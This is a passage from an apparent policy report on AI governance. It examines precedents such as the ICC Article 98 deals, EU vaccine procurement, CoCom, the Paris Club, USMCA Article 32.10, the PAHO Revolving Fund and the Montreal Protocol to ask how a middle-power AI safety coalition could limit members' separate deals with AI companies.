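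In *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, the political scientist Judith Kelley (2007) studied why some governments signed and others refused. She acknowledges that American power and the threat of sanctions explain some of the signatures. But many governments that refused stressed the court's moral value, and those with a strong rule of law at home stressed the importance of keeping their word.

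Kelley uses this to address an old dispute over whether treaties merely screen states, because only governments that would have complied anyway join, or also constrain them afterwards. Kelley concludes that treaties do both. If a government refuses an offer because it has already promised the opposite, the promise has changed its conduct. A safety coalition would need its own commitments to have the same effect.

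A government's stated reason for refusing may not be its real one. Countries with a strong rule of law also tend to be richer and to depend less on the United States. Nooruddin and Lockwood Payton (2010), in *Dynamics of Influence in International Politics*, examined the same decisions and found that a country's relative power and its dependence on the United States helped to explain them, while alliances mattered less than scholars had believed. Their study had an advantage over most research on sanctions, which covers only the cases in which a government chose to make a threat, because the United States had asked every country. The two studies are compatible if legal commitment makes a government willing to refuse and independence from the United States lets it withstand the consequences.

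### The EU's guidance to its members

The EU did not forbid its members to negotiate with Washington. On 30 September 2002 its foreign ministers adopted guiding principles that any agreement would have to meet. Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *EU Council Rejects US "Article 98" Agreements* (2002) reproduces the draft text, which includes these terms:

- signing the American draft as it stood would conflict with a court member's obligations;
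- any agreement must ensure that the home country investigates suspects and, where there is enough evidence, prosecutes them;
- it may cover only people whom a government has sent abroad, and no nationals of court members;
- each country must approve it through its own constitutional procedures.

The text also suggested an end date or a review clause. It was in effect an early safety floor, since it left governments free to make a deal but set minimum terms for it.

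Supporters of the court disagreed about the principles. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court, a network of campaign groups, welcomed them as a minimum standard. Human Rights Watch (2002) called them so vague that they made "a mockery" of the EU's position. It objected that they gave the court no way to check whether a national investigation was genuine and did not require the United States to prosecute anyone.

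None of the 15 EU members was among the 38 countries that had publicly concluded an agreement by June 2003. The guidance may have helped, but most EU members belonged to NATO and were exempt from the aid cuts, so they had little to lose by refusing. The countries waiting to join the EU are a better test of the guidance. Bolton complained that the EU was imposing an "unfair choice" on them by insisting that they do nothing to weaken the court. Romania had signed in August 2002, before the EU adopted its principles. But Baltic and other eastern European countries refused to sign and were among those that lost American military aid in July 2003. They probably refused because EU membership was worth much more to them than the aid.

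The EU also sent its principles to court members outside Europe that were considering an agreement. In June 2003, campaigners said that the EU's revised position called for the first time for preventing countries from signing. Five months later, a statement to the Irish parliament, published by the Oireachtas (2003), was more cautious and denied that the aim was to stop the United States from seeking agreements. The EU perhaps didn't need to be explicit in public, since a candidate country would have understood what it wanted.

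The court's membership grew from about 90 in 2003 to 104 by March 2007, so the campaign did not stop countries from joining. Its more recent losses have come from members openly leaving. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger formally began to withdraw in 2026, and Chad and Venezuela announced in July that they were also withdrawing, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Venezuela was one of the twelve countries that had no agreement with the United States and faced aid cuts.

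### Which case is closest to AI deals

| | COVAX | Investment treaties | International Criminal Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who offered the deals | Manufacturers, to governments that often approached them first | Rich governments with standard texts | The US government, to every country |
| Did members compete for something scarce? | Yes, for early doses | Yes, for foreign investment | Hardly; one country's aid did not depend on another's refusal |
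| Legal force of the common commitment | No duty to buy only through the pool | UN resolutions with no duty to refuse treaties | A binding treaty |
| Result | Less than half the target delivered | Very wide signing, with some large countries late | About 100 signatures, but many members refused |

The court was the only one of the three coalitions with a binding commitment, and the only one that many members defended even when it hurt them. It was also the only one whose members weren't competing with each other. If Peru refused the American offer, for example, its aid didn't go to Ecuador. Three cases aren't enough to separate the effect of binding law from the effect of not competing. Kelley's evidence suggests that the legal promise had some effect of its own, but it doesn't show whether members would have kept the same promise while competing for vaccines or factories.

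The investment treaties resemble AI deals most, at least for data centres. A company building one can usually choose among several countries, so each government has reason to offer friendlier rules than its neighbours, and it can do so while still supporting a common position in international meetings. Oil and metal exporters signed the treaties more slowly, and there is probably a parallel in AI. Norway's cheap hydropower and the Netherlands' chipmaking machines are hard to find elsewhere, so these two countries should face less pressure to match other governments' concessions than a country offering only land and an ordinary grid connection.

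Investment treaties bind the host country and let investors sue it, whereas the memorandum with OpenAI would constrain Chile as much only if its public services came to depend on the company.

The other two cases fit particular kinds of AI deal better. When the US government readmitted customers to the newest models a few at a time in June 2026, foreign governments were in a similar position to countries waiting for vaccines. The draft letter on Pax Silica is closer to the campaign against the court, because one government would set a condition for everyone. The members that refused to go along with that campaign offer a coalition only limited reassurance, since most of them risked modest sums in military aid, while Kazakhstan's planned data centre alone is worth $10 billion and can't open without American chips.

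## Legal limits on separate deals

Governments that joined COVAX could still buy vaccines wherever they liked, but other groups have restricted their members' separate deals. Under the strictest rules, members give up the power to negotiate at all. Under the loosest, a member may sign any deal, but the others can then end their agreement with it. Governments have not reliably obeyed strict rules more than loose ones.

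### Trade agreements that only the EU can make

EU members cannot make their own trade agreements. Article 3 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU gives the Union "exclusive competence" over trade policy. Article 207 applies this to "tariff and trade agreements relating to trade in goods and services" and to foreign direct investment. The Commission asks the Council, where the national governments sit, for permission to open talks. It then negotiates for all 27 countries, consulting a committee of national officials. If a government made its own deal, the Commission could take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine a state that ignores its judgment.

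Courts hardly need to enforce the rule for tariffs. French customs officers charge the common EU tariff, so a French promise of lower tariffs would be worthless to an exporter.

Aviation was a harder case because it was less clear how much authority governments had given up. In the 1990s the United States signed "open skies" agreements with individual European countries, including several small ones, and their neighbours risked losing passengers to airports with more American flights. The Commission sued, and in November 2002 the court ruled against eight member states over these agreements. Most of the eight had bargained over matters that common EU rules already covered. The EU signed its own agreement with Washington in 2007, but by then airlines had been flying under the separate agreements for years.

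The EU also took over responsibility for investment treaties, which governments had once competed to sign, when foreign direct investment became an EU matter in 2009. Its members then had more than a thousand of these treaties with outside countries. A 2012 regulation lets governments keep them until the EU replaces them, but requires governments to get the Commission's permission to negotiate new ones.

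These limits do not stop a member from signing a political statement, which is why Germany and the Netherlands could join Pax Silica separately on the day the EU joined. They also do not stop a ministry from buying AI services, because the ministry is then a customer and is not making trade policy. Middle powers on several continents are also unlikely to give up comparable authority for the sake of AI safety, since European states did so as part of a common market built over decades.

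### The EU's ban on parallel vaccine talks

Health policy remains mostly a national matter in the EU, so in 2020 its members needed a separate agreement to buy Covid-19 vaccines together. Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands had already formed a small buying group and negotiated preliminary terms with AstraZeneca for 300 million doses. In June the health ministers asked the Commission to negotiate for all 27 members, and the four merged their group into the common scheme, according to the German government's answer to questions in parliament, *Förderung von Forschung und Entwicklung eines Impfstoffes gegen SARS-CoV-2*.

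In Article 7 of the agreement, set out in the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Decision on approving the agreement with Member States* (2020), governments promised "not to launch their own procedures for advance purchase" of the same vaccine from the same manufacturers. If the Commission planned a contract that obliged governments to buy, each had five working days to opt out. A government that opted out could negotiate with the manufacturer itself, but only after the EU had signed. Senior officials from every participating country sat on a steering board, and the Commission could open talks with a manufacturer only if at least four countries supported it.

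Germany made a separate arrangement within three months. On 8 September 2020 its health ministry signed a memorandum of understanding with BioNTech for up to 30 million doses, according to the German government's *COVID-19-Impfstoffbeschaffung von Bund und EU* (2021). That would add up to almost half to the 64 million doses Germany expected from the first EU contract with BioNTech and its partner Pfizer, which followed ten weeks later. The ministry also signed a memorandum with CureVac for up to 20 million doses and a term sheet with IDT Biologika for up to 5 million. All three companies had received German research grants, including €375 million for BioNTech, and Germany expected a reasonable share of their production in return.

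The BioNTech memorandum became the subject of a public dispute in January 2021. Banks (2021), in *European Commission denies Germany breaking ranks on COVID-19 vaccines buying strategy*, reported that the German ministry said the EU had known about the memorandum, but that the Commission seemed unaware of any such deal. A Commission spokesman called the ban on parallel talks a "political commitment" and said he understood the 30 million doses to be part of an extra 100 million that the EU was trying to secure. The German health minister, Jens Spahn, argued that national deals were possible once the EU had its own contract, as long as they did not disrupt supplies to other members. But Germany had signed its memorandum before the EU contract, and Article 7 allowed only countries that had opted out to negotiate separately. Germany had not opted out.

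The Commission then took a harder line. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that members were not allowed to negotiate in parallel, and the German ministry replied that its agreement did not affect the EU's contracts, Seythal and Rinke reported for Reuters. On 12 January the health commissioner, Stella Kyriakides, wrote to all health ministers, calling Article 7 a "binding commitment under Union law" and asking for copies of any bilateral agreements that governments had considered (Kyriakides 2021). She warned that two contracts for the same vaccine would probably have overlapping delivery dates, so one country's extra doses could delay everyone else's.

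It is doubtful whether a court would have enforced the ban. The German parliament's research service examined the question that month in *Zur unionsrechtlichen Bewertung der Beschaffung von Impfstoffen durch Mitgliedstaaten* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021). It found that the memorandum probably conflicted with Article 7, even though Germany had dealt with BioNTech alone and the EU with both BioNTech and Pfizer. But it seriously doubted that the article was legally binding. The EU regulation behind the scheme let the Commission buy on members' behalf but did not provide for a ban on national purchases, and the EU treaties leave vaccine buying mainly to national governments. Germany might still have broken its general duty of loyal cooperation if its deal had led BioNTech to deliver less to the EU, deliver later or charge more, but the research service did not have the information to decide that.

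At the end of January 2021, Germany was still negotiating over whether to turn the memorandum into a firm order. When asked that same week why it had not bought doses that the EU had turned down, the government cited Article 7 as a reason. So the ban influenced what German officials would defend in public, though it had not kept them from talking to BioNTech. Austria seems to have taken the ban seriously too. A ministry's answer held by the Austrian Parliament shows that the government sought legal advice in March and April 2021 on whether it could buy vaccines in parallel.

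Hungary bought two vaccines separately without breaking the rule, because the EU was not negotiating with either manufacturer. It ordered two million doses of Russia's Sputnik V and five million of China's Sinopharm vaccine, on top of 12 million doses it had contracted through the EU (Social Europe's *Hungary's Covid-19 wars*). A Commission spokesman confirmed that members could buy vaccines outside the common strategy, though they would take on some liability (Macau Business' *Hungary orders two million doses of Russian vaccine*). Slovakia also ordered two million doses of Sputnik V, according to Agence Europe's *Commission states that no discussions are underway for group purchase*, which also mentions Czech interest.

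These purchases probably made Hungary less interested in joint purchases. In May 2021 it was the only member to opt out of a third contract with Pfizer and BioNTech, for up to 1.8 billion doses, RFE/RL reported. A minister said half the population had received a first dose and the country had plenty in reserve, according to Channels Television's *Hungary Opts Out Of New EU Vaccine Contract* (2021). A ban on separate deals with named suppliers therefore lets a member build up an alternative supply from others and later opt out of the joint purchase without breaking a rule.

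### CoCom and the unanimous exception

During the Cold War, Western governments tried to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* describes CoCom, which had no treaty, as a "gentlemen's understanding" among the NATO countries except Iceland, joined by Japan and Australia. The members kept a common list of controlled goods. Before a company could sell a listed machine to the Soviet Union, its government had to ask the committee in Paris for an exception, which any member could veto.

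In the five-member example, a consent rule of this kind made the coalition most expensive to break up, because a buyer could no longer choose which members to pay. CoCom's members could apply their consent rule strictly when they agreed on the danger. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded its partners to allow no exceptions, according to the US National Academies.

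However, the veto applied only to sales that governments reported. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company majority-owned by Toshiba, secretly sold the Soviet Union eight computer-guided machines for milling ship propellers. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the computers and software. American officials feared that the machines would let the Soviet navy build quieter submarines. The exporters had described the machines to the Japanese authorities as a simpler model that needed no exception, so no CoCom member had a chance to object.

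Accounts differ on how the sale came to light. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Case* includes one version in which an employee of a Japanese trading firm involved in the deal tried to blackmail his colleagues and Toshiba Machine, then reported the sale to CoCom. If that is right, CoCom learned of its best-known breach because the people responsible quarrelled. The Norwegian state owned Kongsberg, so even a government that owns an exporter may fail to stop an illegal sale.

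Beyond these two countries, few NATO members seemed to be policing their export laws adequately (Bown 2023). The scandal broke in 1987, when the Reagan administration was trying to loosen American controls, and the anger in Congress nearly stopped those reforms.

That anger led to stricter enforcement, which the committee had not achieved. CoCom's members discussed stiffer national penalties and a shorter list of controlled goods, partly to dissuade Congress from punishing Toshiba and Kongsberg, according to Tech Insider's *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*. Congress still imposed trade sanctions in 1988. Nearly three years after the scandal, the National Academies judged that Japan was enforcing its controls far more rigorously than ever before. A shorter list probably also helped, because inspectors could concentrate on the goods that mattered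 and companies had fewer reasons to cheat.

CoCom's members accepted a veto over their companies' sales while they shared an enemy and depended on American protection. CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, leaves each government to decide on its own exports. A safety coalition of middle powers would start without a shared enemy or dependence on American protection.

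### Energy agreements and review before signing

EU governments may still negotiate energy agreements with outside countries, but since 2012 they have had to submit them to the Commission. Under the original rules, they submitted each agreement after it was final. By early 2016 they had reported 124 agreements. The Commission doubted that 17 of them complied with EU law, and no government had managed to renegotiate or end any of the 17.

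The review came too late because a government that has ratified a treaty can't change it without the other country's consent, and many of the agreements had no clause for ending them early. If the Commission then objects, the government has to break either EU law or its promise to the supplier. Six EU members faced this choice over South Stream, a planned Russian gas pipeline. In December 2013 the Commission told them that their agreements with Moscow broke EU law and that they should renegotiate. Russia, which had no reason to accept worse terms, cancelled the pipeline a year later.

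The Commission proposed an earlier review in February 2016, according to *Intergovernmental agreements in the field of energy*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS). The proposal led to the European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2017/684* (2017), which has applied since May 2017. A government negotiating a gas or oil agreement must now submit the draft after the main terms are settled but before the talks close. The Commission has five weeks to raise doubts and twelve weeks to give a full opinion, and the government may not sign in the meantime. The government must then take "utmost account" of the opinion. It can still sign against the Commission's advice, but it might face a lawsuit.

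Reviewing a deal before signature also affects the bargaining. A minister can tell the supplier that a clause will not pass review, and the supplier may drop it to save the deal. The Commission can also help with the drafting. The decision gave it until May 2018 to develop model clauses with the member governments, as a summary at Parlementaire Monitor explains, so that a small country would not have to work out its own response to a large supplier's demands.

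The main gap is that the duty to submit a draft agreement between states does not cover contracts between companies. In September 2021, Hungary's state energy group, MVM, signed a 15-year contract to buy gas from Russia's Gazprom. The duty did not apply because both parties were companies, even though the Hungarian government controlled MVM and the Russian government controlled Gazprom. A rule with the same wording would not cover an AI agreement between a state-owned cloud company and OpenAI.

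### Comparable terms for other creditors

The Paris Club is a group of creditor governments that renegotiate the debts of countries in trouble. These countries also owe money to creditors outside the club, who can seek separate deals. Suppose a country owes 60 to the club's members and 40 to a bank, but can pay only 50. If everyone accepts half, the club receives 30 and the bank 20. If the bank insists on its full 40, the club receives only 10, and the debt relief it grants mostly benefits the bank.

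The club therefore makes the debtor promise to seek "a treatment on comparable terms" from its other creditors. Paris Club's *What does comparability of treatment mean?* says these include governments outside the club, banks, bondholders and suppliers. The terms need not be identical, since a bond and a government loan can provide relief in different ways. The G20 group of large economies has adopted the same principle in its Common Framework for poorer countries' debts. Under the G20's *Template MoU Common Framework* (2026), the debtor commits to seeking terms "at least as favorable" and to submitting its proposals to the committee of creditor governments.

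That reporting duty gives the committee a chance to object before the debtor settles with a bank. The committee can also withhold the relief the debtor needs. But the promise binds only the debtor, and a creditor outside the club can refuse. The World Bank's *Achieving Comparability of Treatment under the G20's Common Framework* gives the example of Chad, whose main commercial creditor was the trading company Glencore. Chad had pledged oil revenue as security for the loan and kept making regular payments, so Glencore had little reason to offer relief.

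Some private creditors negotiated terms first and then asked the club to accept them, which the World Bank calls "reverse comparability". The club refused because the first settlement sets the standard for everyone else, and governments did not want banks to set it for them.

Disagreements over what counts as comparable also take time. Eight recent debt restructurings took more than two and a half years on average, and the Center for Global Development's *Comparability of Treatment* identifies such disagreements as apparently a main cause of the delays. Comparing a discount on chips with early access to a model would be much harder than comparing two repayment schedules. Companies also usually finish negotiating a data centre deal in less time than those creditors took to agree.

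### Article 32.10 of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement

The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) leaves each member free to sign trade agreements with other countries, but Article 32.10 allows the other two to respond if one signs a free trade agreement with a "non-market country" (International Trade Administration, *Exceptions and General Provisions*, 2023). A country meets that definition if, when the three signed the USMCA, at least one of them treated it as a non-market economy and none had a free trade agreement with it. Kelley Drye's *China Lingers in the Background of USMCA* notes that China is the obvious example.

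The procedure has four stages:

- at least three months before opening talks, the member tells the other two;
- if they ask, it gives them as much information as possible about its aims;
- at least 30 days before signing, it lets them review the full text, including annexes and side instruments;
- if it enters into the agreement, the others may "terminate this Agreement on six months' notice" and replace it with one between themselves.

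Baker McKenzie (2026) describes the article as a deterrent that works through transparency and does not forbid anything. The threat to terminate adds less than it seems to, because any of the three countries can already leave the trade agreement for any reason on six months' notice. The provision for a replacement agreement is more useful. It keeps all the existing terms except those the remaining two countries agree to drop, so they can exclude the third without negotiating a new trade agreement from scratch. This makes the threat more believable, because punishing the defector burdens the other two less.

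Neither Canada nor Mexico has signed a free trade agreement with China since then, but the article may not be the reason. Canada's exploratory talks with Beijing had already stalled in 2017. The three countries signed their agreement on 30 November 2018, and the next day Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive, at the request of the United States. Canada's relations with China were so bad for the next few years that an agreement would have been unlikely even without the article.

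In January 2026, Canada agreed to admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a low tariff, and China agreed to cut its duties on Canadian canola. This was not a free trade agreement, so Article 32.10 did not obviously apply. President Trump still threatened a 100 per cent tariff on Canadian goods if Canada made a deal with China. Carney answered that Canada had no intention of seeking a free trade agreement with China and would respect its obligations. The tariff threat put more immediate pressure on Canada than the article did, but the article gave Carney a clear limit that he could commit to respecting.

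The United States may want a wider rule. Before the trade agreement's 2026 review, the US trade representative expressed interest in closer "alignment on economic security" with Canada and Mexico, according to a CNAS white paper (2025) that offers model text. A clause on economic security could cover chips or AI far more easily than one on free trade agreements. It would also give the United States another way to object if Canada joined a safety coalition whose rules Washington disliked.

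### Rules that reach contracts with companies

Most of the AI agreements that middle powers have signed are with companies, and three of the six rules would miss them.

| Rule | Does it cover deals with companies? | Who can check a deal before it is final? | What can happen to a member or debtor that breaks the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU trade authority | No | The Commission, which does the negotiating | Court judgment, then fines |
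| EU vaccine agreement | Yes, with the same manufacturers | No one, unless the member reports it | The text sets no penalty |
| CoCom | Yes, through export licences | Every member, if the exporter is honest | No common penalty; possible American sanctions |
| EU energy review | No | The Commission, for gas and oil | Court case if the agreement breaks EU law |
| Paris Club | Yes, including banks and suppliers | The creditors, if the debtor reports its proposals | Creditors can withhold relief |
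| Article 32.10 | No | The other two countries | Loss of the three-way trade agreement |

The vaccine agreement restricted governments as buyers, while CoCom restricted sellers by requiring companies to get their government's licence to export. Restricting sellers gives a government more control, since it can punish the company itself, but it works only for countries where the sellers are based. Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so middle powers could use export licences for Dutch chipmaking machines but hardly at all for frontier models. They all deal with the leading developers as buyers, so the vaccine agreement is the closer precedent, despite its poor enforcement.

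It was weak partly because Article 7 did not require a government to tell the steering board about its own talks, even though the board included officials from all the participating countries. Kyriakides had to ask for copies four months after Germany signed. The energy review and Article 32.10 avoid this problem by requiring disclosure, so a government that stays silent breaks the rules even if its deal turns out to be harmless.

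A rule that applies only once a government signs a binding contract would have missed the German memorandum, which was not yet a purchase, and Chile's memorandum with OpenAI. The EU's energy decision covers non-binding instruments, but governments may choose whether to report them. They had resisted a stricter duty, presumably because diplomats often sign such texts and do not want to clear each one with Brussels.

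Someone also has to review what governments disclose. The Commission has lawyers, deadlines and the right to go to court, so it can make a doubtful clause a real problem for a minister. Under Article 32.10, the reviewers are the other two governments, which may judge a text by their own trade interests. CoCom's members had the same conflict of interest, since a government could block a foreign company's sale and hope to win the customer later.

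Political consequences explain much of the rest. Germany risked some embarrassment in January 2021, when its voters were angry about too few vaccines and few would have thanked the government for declining more. Japan faced the loss of sales in its largest export market. Judging by legal form alone, one would expect the opposite result, because the vaccine ban was at least a written agreement and CoCom was an informal understanding. Enforcement mattered more, since the United States cared enough about CoCom to penalize a breach heavily and nobody did that for the vaccine agreement.

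Companies may object that their contracts are confidential. The EU's vaccine contracts were also confidential, including their prices, but officials from every participating country could follow the negotiations because steering board members first had to sign strict confidentiality and conflict-of-interest agreements. Article 32.10 similarly lets a member demand that the others keep a draft secret. Security is a stronger excuse, because another article of the same trade agreement lets a country withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. A government could make that claim about almost any agreement on AI for its armed forces or cyber defence.

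## Shared benefits, compensation and penalties

A member is more likely to obey limits on separate deals if it would lose something it values by leaving the coalition. The coalition can offer benefits that members couldn't get alone, compensate members that find its rules expensive to follow, or penalise those that leave. Governments have tried all three approaches with vaccines, ozone-damaging chemicals and company taxes.

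### How the Revolving Fund buys vaccines

The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), the international health agency for the Americas, runs a Revolving Fund that buys vaccines for its members. Each year health ministries estimate how many doses they will need. PAHO adds up the estimates, invites manufacturers to bid and signs supply agreements, and every member pays the same price for a given vaccine. Members can buy on credit and have 60 days to pay, according to the operating manual (PAHO, 2025). They also pay a charge of 4.25 per cent, of which 2.5 percentage points go into the capital that finances the credit and the rest covers administration, according to PAHO's *Report on the Charge Assessed on the Procurement of Public Health Supplies* (2024).

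The Fund began operating in 1979 with eight countries and six vaccines. By 2008, 41 countries and territories were buying through it, and its annual purchases had grown from $2.3 million to $271.7 million, according to PAHO's *The Pan American Health Organization Revolving Fund for Vaccine Procurement* (2009). Participation has stayed at about that level. PAHO (2026) counts 42 countries and territories in 2025, including users of a sister fund for medicines.

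Small countries gain most. In a presentation on a common pneumococcal vaccine, PAHO estimates that countries of 10 to 50 million people in other regions pay two or three times the price PAHO gets, and that a small country's costs could rise five to ten times. These are PAHO's own estimates, but they are plausible, since a Caribbean island has little to offer a manufacturer that could sell to Brazil.

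Members may also buy elsewhere. *Seasonal Influenza Vaccination Programs in the Americas* reports that 32 of the 41 countries and territories with flu vaccination programmes get their vaccine through the Fund, while Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and others make it or buy it directly. The Fund has operated for decades despite such separate purchases, but it would have more bargaining power with the large countries' orders. To attract those orders, PAHO proposed in 2024 waiving the 2.5-point part of the charge on large purchases of some expensive products.

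Argentina recently showed how strongly this kind of benefit can hold a member. Javier Milei's government completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization on 17 March 2026 but stayed in PAHO, MercoPress (2026) reported. The government resented international health rules, which governments negotiate at the WHO, but getting vaccines through the Fund saved it money. Argentina gets about 80 per cent of the vaccines for its national programme this way, according to RAPS's *Latin America Roundup*. Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist* notes that Argentine officials have repeatedly cited the Fund as a reason for staying in PAHO.

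A member of a safety coalition could do the same, using the shared computers while ignoring the common test. To prevent this, the coalition would have to make access to the computers depend on using the test. The Revolving Fund sets conditions of this kind on a modest scale. A government can use it only if it has a budget for vaccines, a manager for its vaccination programme and a plan covering at least five years. These conditions are easy to defend because they help the vaccines reach people. A coalition could give confidential test results only to members with a working testing body.

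### The dispute over the lowest price

The Fund's contracts also include a most-favoured-nation clause, which requires manufacturers to give it their lowest price. The agreed price is a maximum for one year, and a manufacturer that later offers the vaccine for less must offer the Fund that lower price.

Such a clause makes it expensive to lure one member away. Suppose the Fund buys 10 million doses at $15, including 1 million for one country, and the manufacturer offers that country a separate price of $12. The discount costs the manufacturer $3 million without the clause and $30 million with it, because the price of the other 9 million doses also falls to $12.

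The clause led to a long dispute with Gavi, the vaccine financier that later helped to lead COVAX, and with the World Bank. In 2008 the Fund's price for a pneumococcal vaccine was $26.35 a dose. Guyana, Honduras and Nicaragua, which qualified for Gavi's help, asked Gavi for more money to cover that price. Gavi refused and reaffirmed its support for tiered pricing, in which poorer countries pay less. The World Bank argued that manufacturers would not offer their lowest price to a new scheme for the poorest countries if they then had to offer it to all of Latin America. This objection is serious because a rule that protects members can make a product more expensive for poorer countries outside the group. Some members worried that the poorest among them would start buying more cheaply outside the Fund.

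Moon, Jambert and colleagues (2011), in *A win-win solution?*, report that the manufacturer GSK agreed to supply the next vaccine to Gavi at $7 a dose, falling to $3.50, but would not give PAHO that price. PAHO at first decided not to buy. Brazil meanwhile negotiated its own eight-year agreement, under which it would pay $16 at first and $7 in later years, and GSK would teach a Brazilian public manufacturer to make the vaccine. PAHO then accepted $14.85. Moon and colleagues suggest that Brazil's deal may have set the price for the region. GSK also kept the Gavi and PAHO markets apart by selling two-dose vials to Gavi and single-dose vials to PAHO.

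By 2013 PAHO had made exceptions to its Revolving Fund's pricing terms, and some members complained that outside pressure was undermining the Fund. A draft resolution in PAHO's *Principles of the Pan American Health Organization Revolving Fund for Vaccine Procurement* (2013) asked the director to run the Fund "without exception" and to review the exceptions already made.

An AI coalition could ask for a similar clause in its members' contracts. The clause would probably work for a standard product, such as access to a named model at a published rate, but it would be much weaker for a package like the ones OpenAI offers governments. If different vials were enough to treat Gavi's and PAHO's purchases as not comparable, a company could easily argue that a national version of ChatGPT with training and a start-up fund isn't comparable to anything it sells the other members.

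### Trade limits and payments in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Each country had reason to leave the cuts to others, as in Barrett's models of environmental treaties.

The treaty penalized non-members by restricting trade. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members, then stop exporting them to non-members, and later stop importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Non-members could get an exemption by showing that they met the limits. Each new member left the remaining outsiders with fewer countries to trade these goods with. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, calls participation a strategic complement when one government's decision to join gives others more reason to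 join. The five-member example had no such effect at first, because a country could defect safely as long as the other four stayed.

Developing countries also received ten extra years to meet the limits and money to help them do it. In 1990 the members set up a Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the "incremental costs" of complying. If a refrigerator factory costs $10 million to build with CFCs and $12 million without them, the fund can pay the extra $2 million. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

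It is hard to tell whether the trade limits or the payments mattered more. India had planned to expand its CFC production. According to Inside Climate News, it joined as its potential export market was shrinking and members were promising payments, so its decision doesn't show which mattered more. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* treats trade as central to the treaty, while an OECD study lists the financing mechanism among the Protocol's four main innovations and describes the trade restrictions as novel. Duncan Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996) cites South Korea as a country that joined largely because it feared losing its export markets.

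*Who will win the ozone game?* uses game theory to work out when a combination of payments and sanctions can keep members in an agreement. It argues that developing countries could have bargained for more money, and that the ten-year delay made the agreement less stable. The trade limits probably did the most to persuade countries that exported to members, while the payments probably did the most to persuade large, poor countries that could have kept making CFCs for their own people. Middle powers are mostly rich exporters, so if this is right, trade limits should influence them more than payments.

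The Montreal Protocol's members considered banning imports of goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, and concluded that it wasn't feasible. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator but can't tell from a circuit board whether the factory cleaned it with CFCs. Similarly, a coalition could refuse an untested AI service, but it could hardly recognise a car part that an engineer had designed with one.

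Compensation is harder to calculate for AI than for refrigerators. A government might ask the other members to pay for a data centre that it lost by insisting on a common test. After OpenAI's withdrawals from Norway and Britain, those members could reasonably ask whether the company would have built the data centre without the test. Documented costs, such as hiring evaluators or keeping a second supplier ready, would be easier to compensate.

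### Tariffs in a climate club

The economist William Nordhaus proposed the best-known scheme for penalising outsiders in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members agree on a minimum domestic carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-member countries. The tariff doesn't depend on how much carbon was emitted in making a product, so it is simple to collect and gives countries a reason to join even if they export few polluting goods.

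Nordhaus modelled 15 regions with four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, and tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions made minimal cuts in emissions. At the two lower carbon prices, tariffs of a few per cent brought in all or nearly all regions. A price of $50 required a higher tariff, and at $100 even a 10 per cent tariff could not sustain a large coalition.

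Joining has to cost a country less than staying out. Suppose a country exports $100 billion a year to the club and faces a 3 per cent tariff if it stays out. It would lose up to about $3 billion a year, so it would join if complying cost $2 billion a year but not if it cost $5 billion. A safety coalition with weak penalties might therefore sustain incident reporting, which is cheap, but not a rule that makes members turn away large data centres.

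Nordhaus's results assume that the targets don't retaliate, and he proposed changing trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation against them. A strong target may ignore such a law. In the example above, suppose the club also exports $100 billion to the country. If the country responds with its own 3 per cent tariff, the club's exporters lose up to about $3 billion, which the members might accept. If it responds with a 30 per cent tariff, the exporters could lose ten times as much, and the members would disagree over whose exporters should suffer. The threat of 100 per cent tariffs over Britain's digital tax suggests that Washington might choose the higher tariff.

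The model is more useful for penalties among middle powers, because Canada could do much less damage to the EU than the United States could. But the members would be threatening their closest partners over a commitment many of their voters have never heard of, so they would probably hesitate to carry out the threat.

### The minimum tax and the United States

The global minimum tax was a test of an actual penalty against the United States. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15 per cent tax in every country where they operate. The agreement was meant to stop governments from competing for companies by cutting taxes. That competition resembles the one for AI investment.

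Its design made it almost pointless to stay out. Suppose a company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. The missing 10 points come to $10 million, which three sets of governments can collect in turn:

- the country where the company earned the profit can collect it through a domestic top-up tax;
- if it doesn't, the company's home country can collect it;
- if neither does, other countries where the company operates can collect it under a backstop called the undertaxed profits rule.

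The company pays $10 million in any case, so a government that refuses to join only gives the money to others.

The United States helped negotiate the agreement but never adopted it. It has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but that tax lets a company average high and low rates across countries. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. Congress then considered a clause, section 899, that would have raised taxes on investors from countries whose taxes it judged unfair, including those that used the backstop. On 28 June 2025 the G7 governments announced an understanding that would exempt American groups from the home-country rule and the backstop, and Congress dropped section 899.

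In January 2026 the 147 members of the OECD-led group that manages the tax turned this understanding into a settlement, the "side-by-side" package. Other countries with similar tax systems can apply for the same exemption, but only the United States qualified at the start. The members plan to review the arrangement by 2029.

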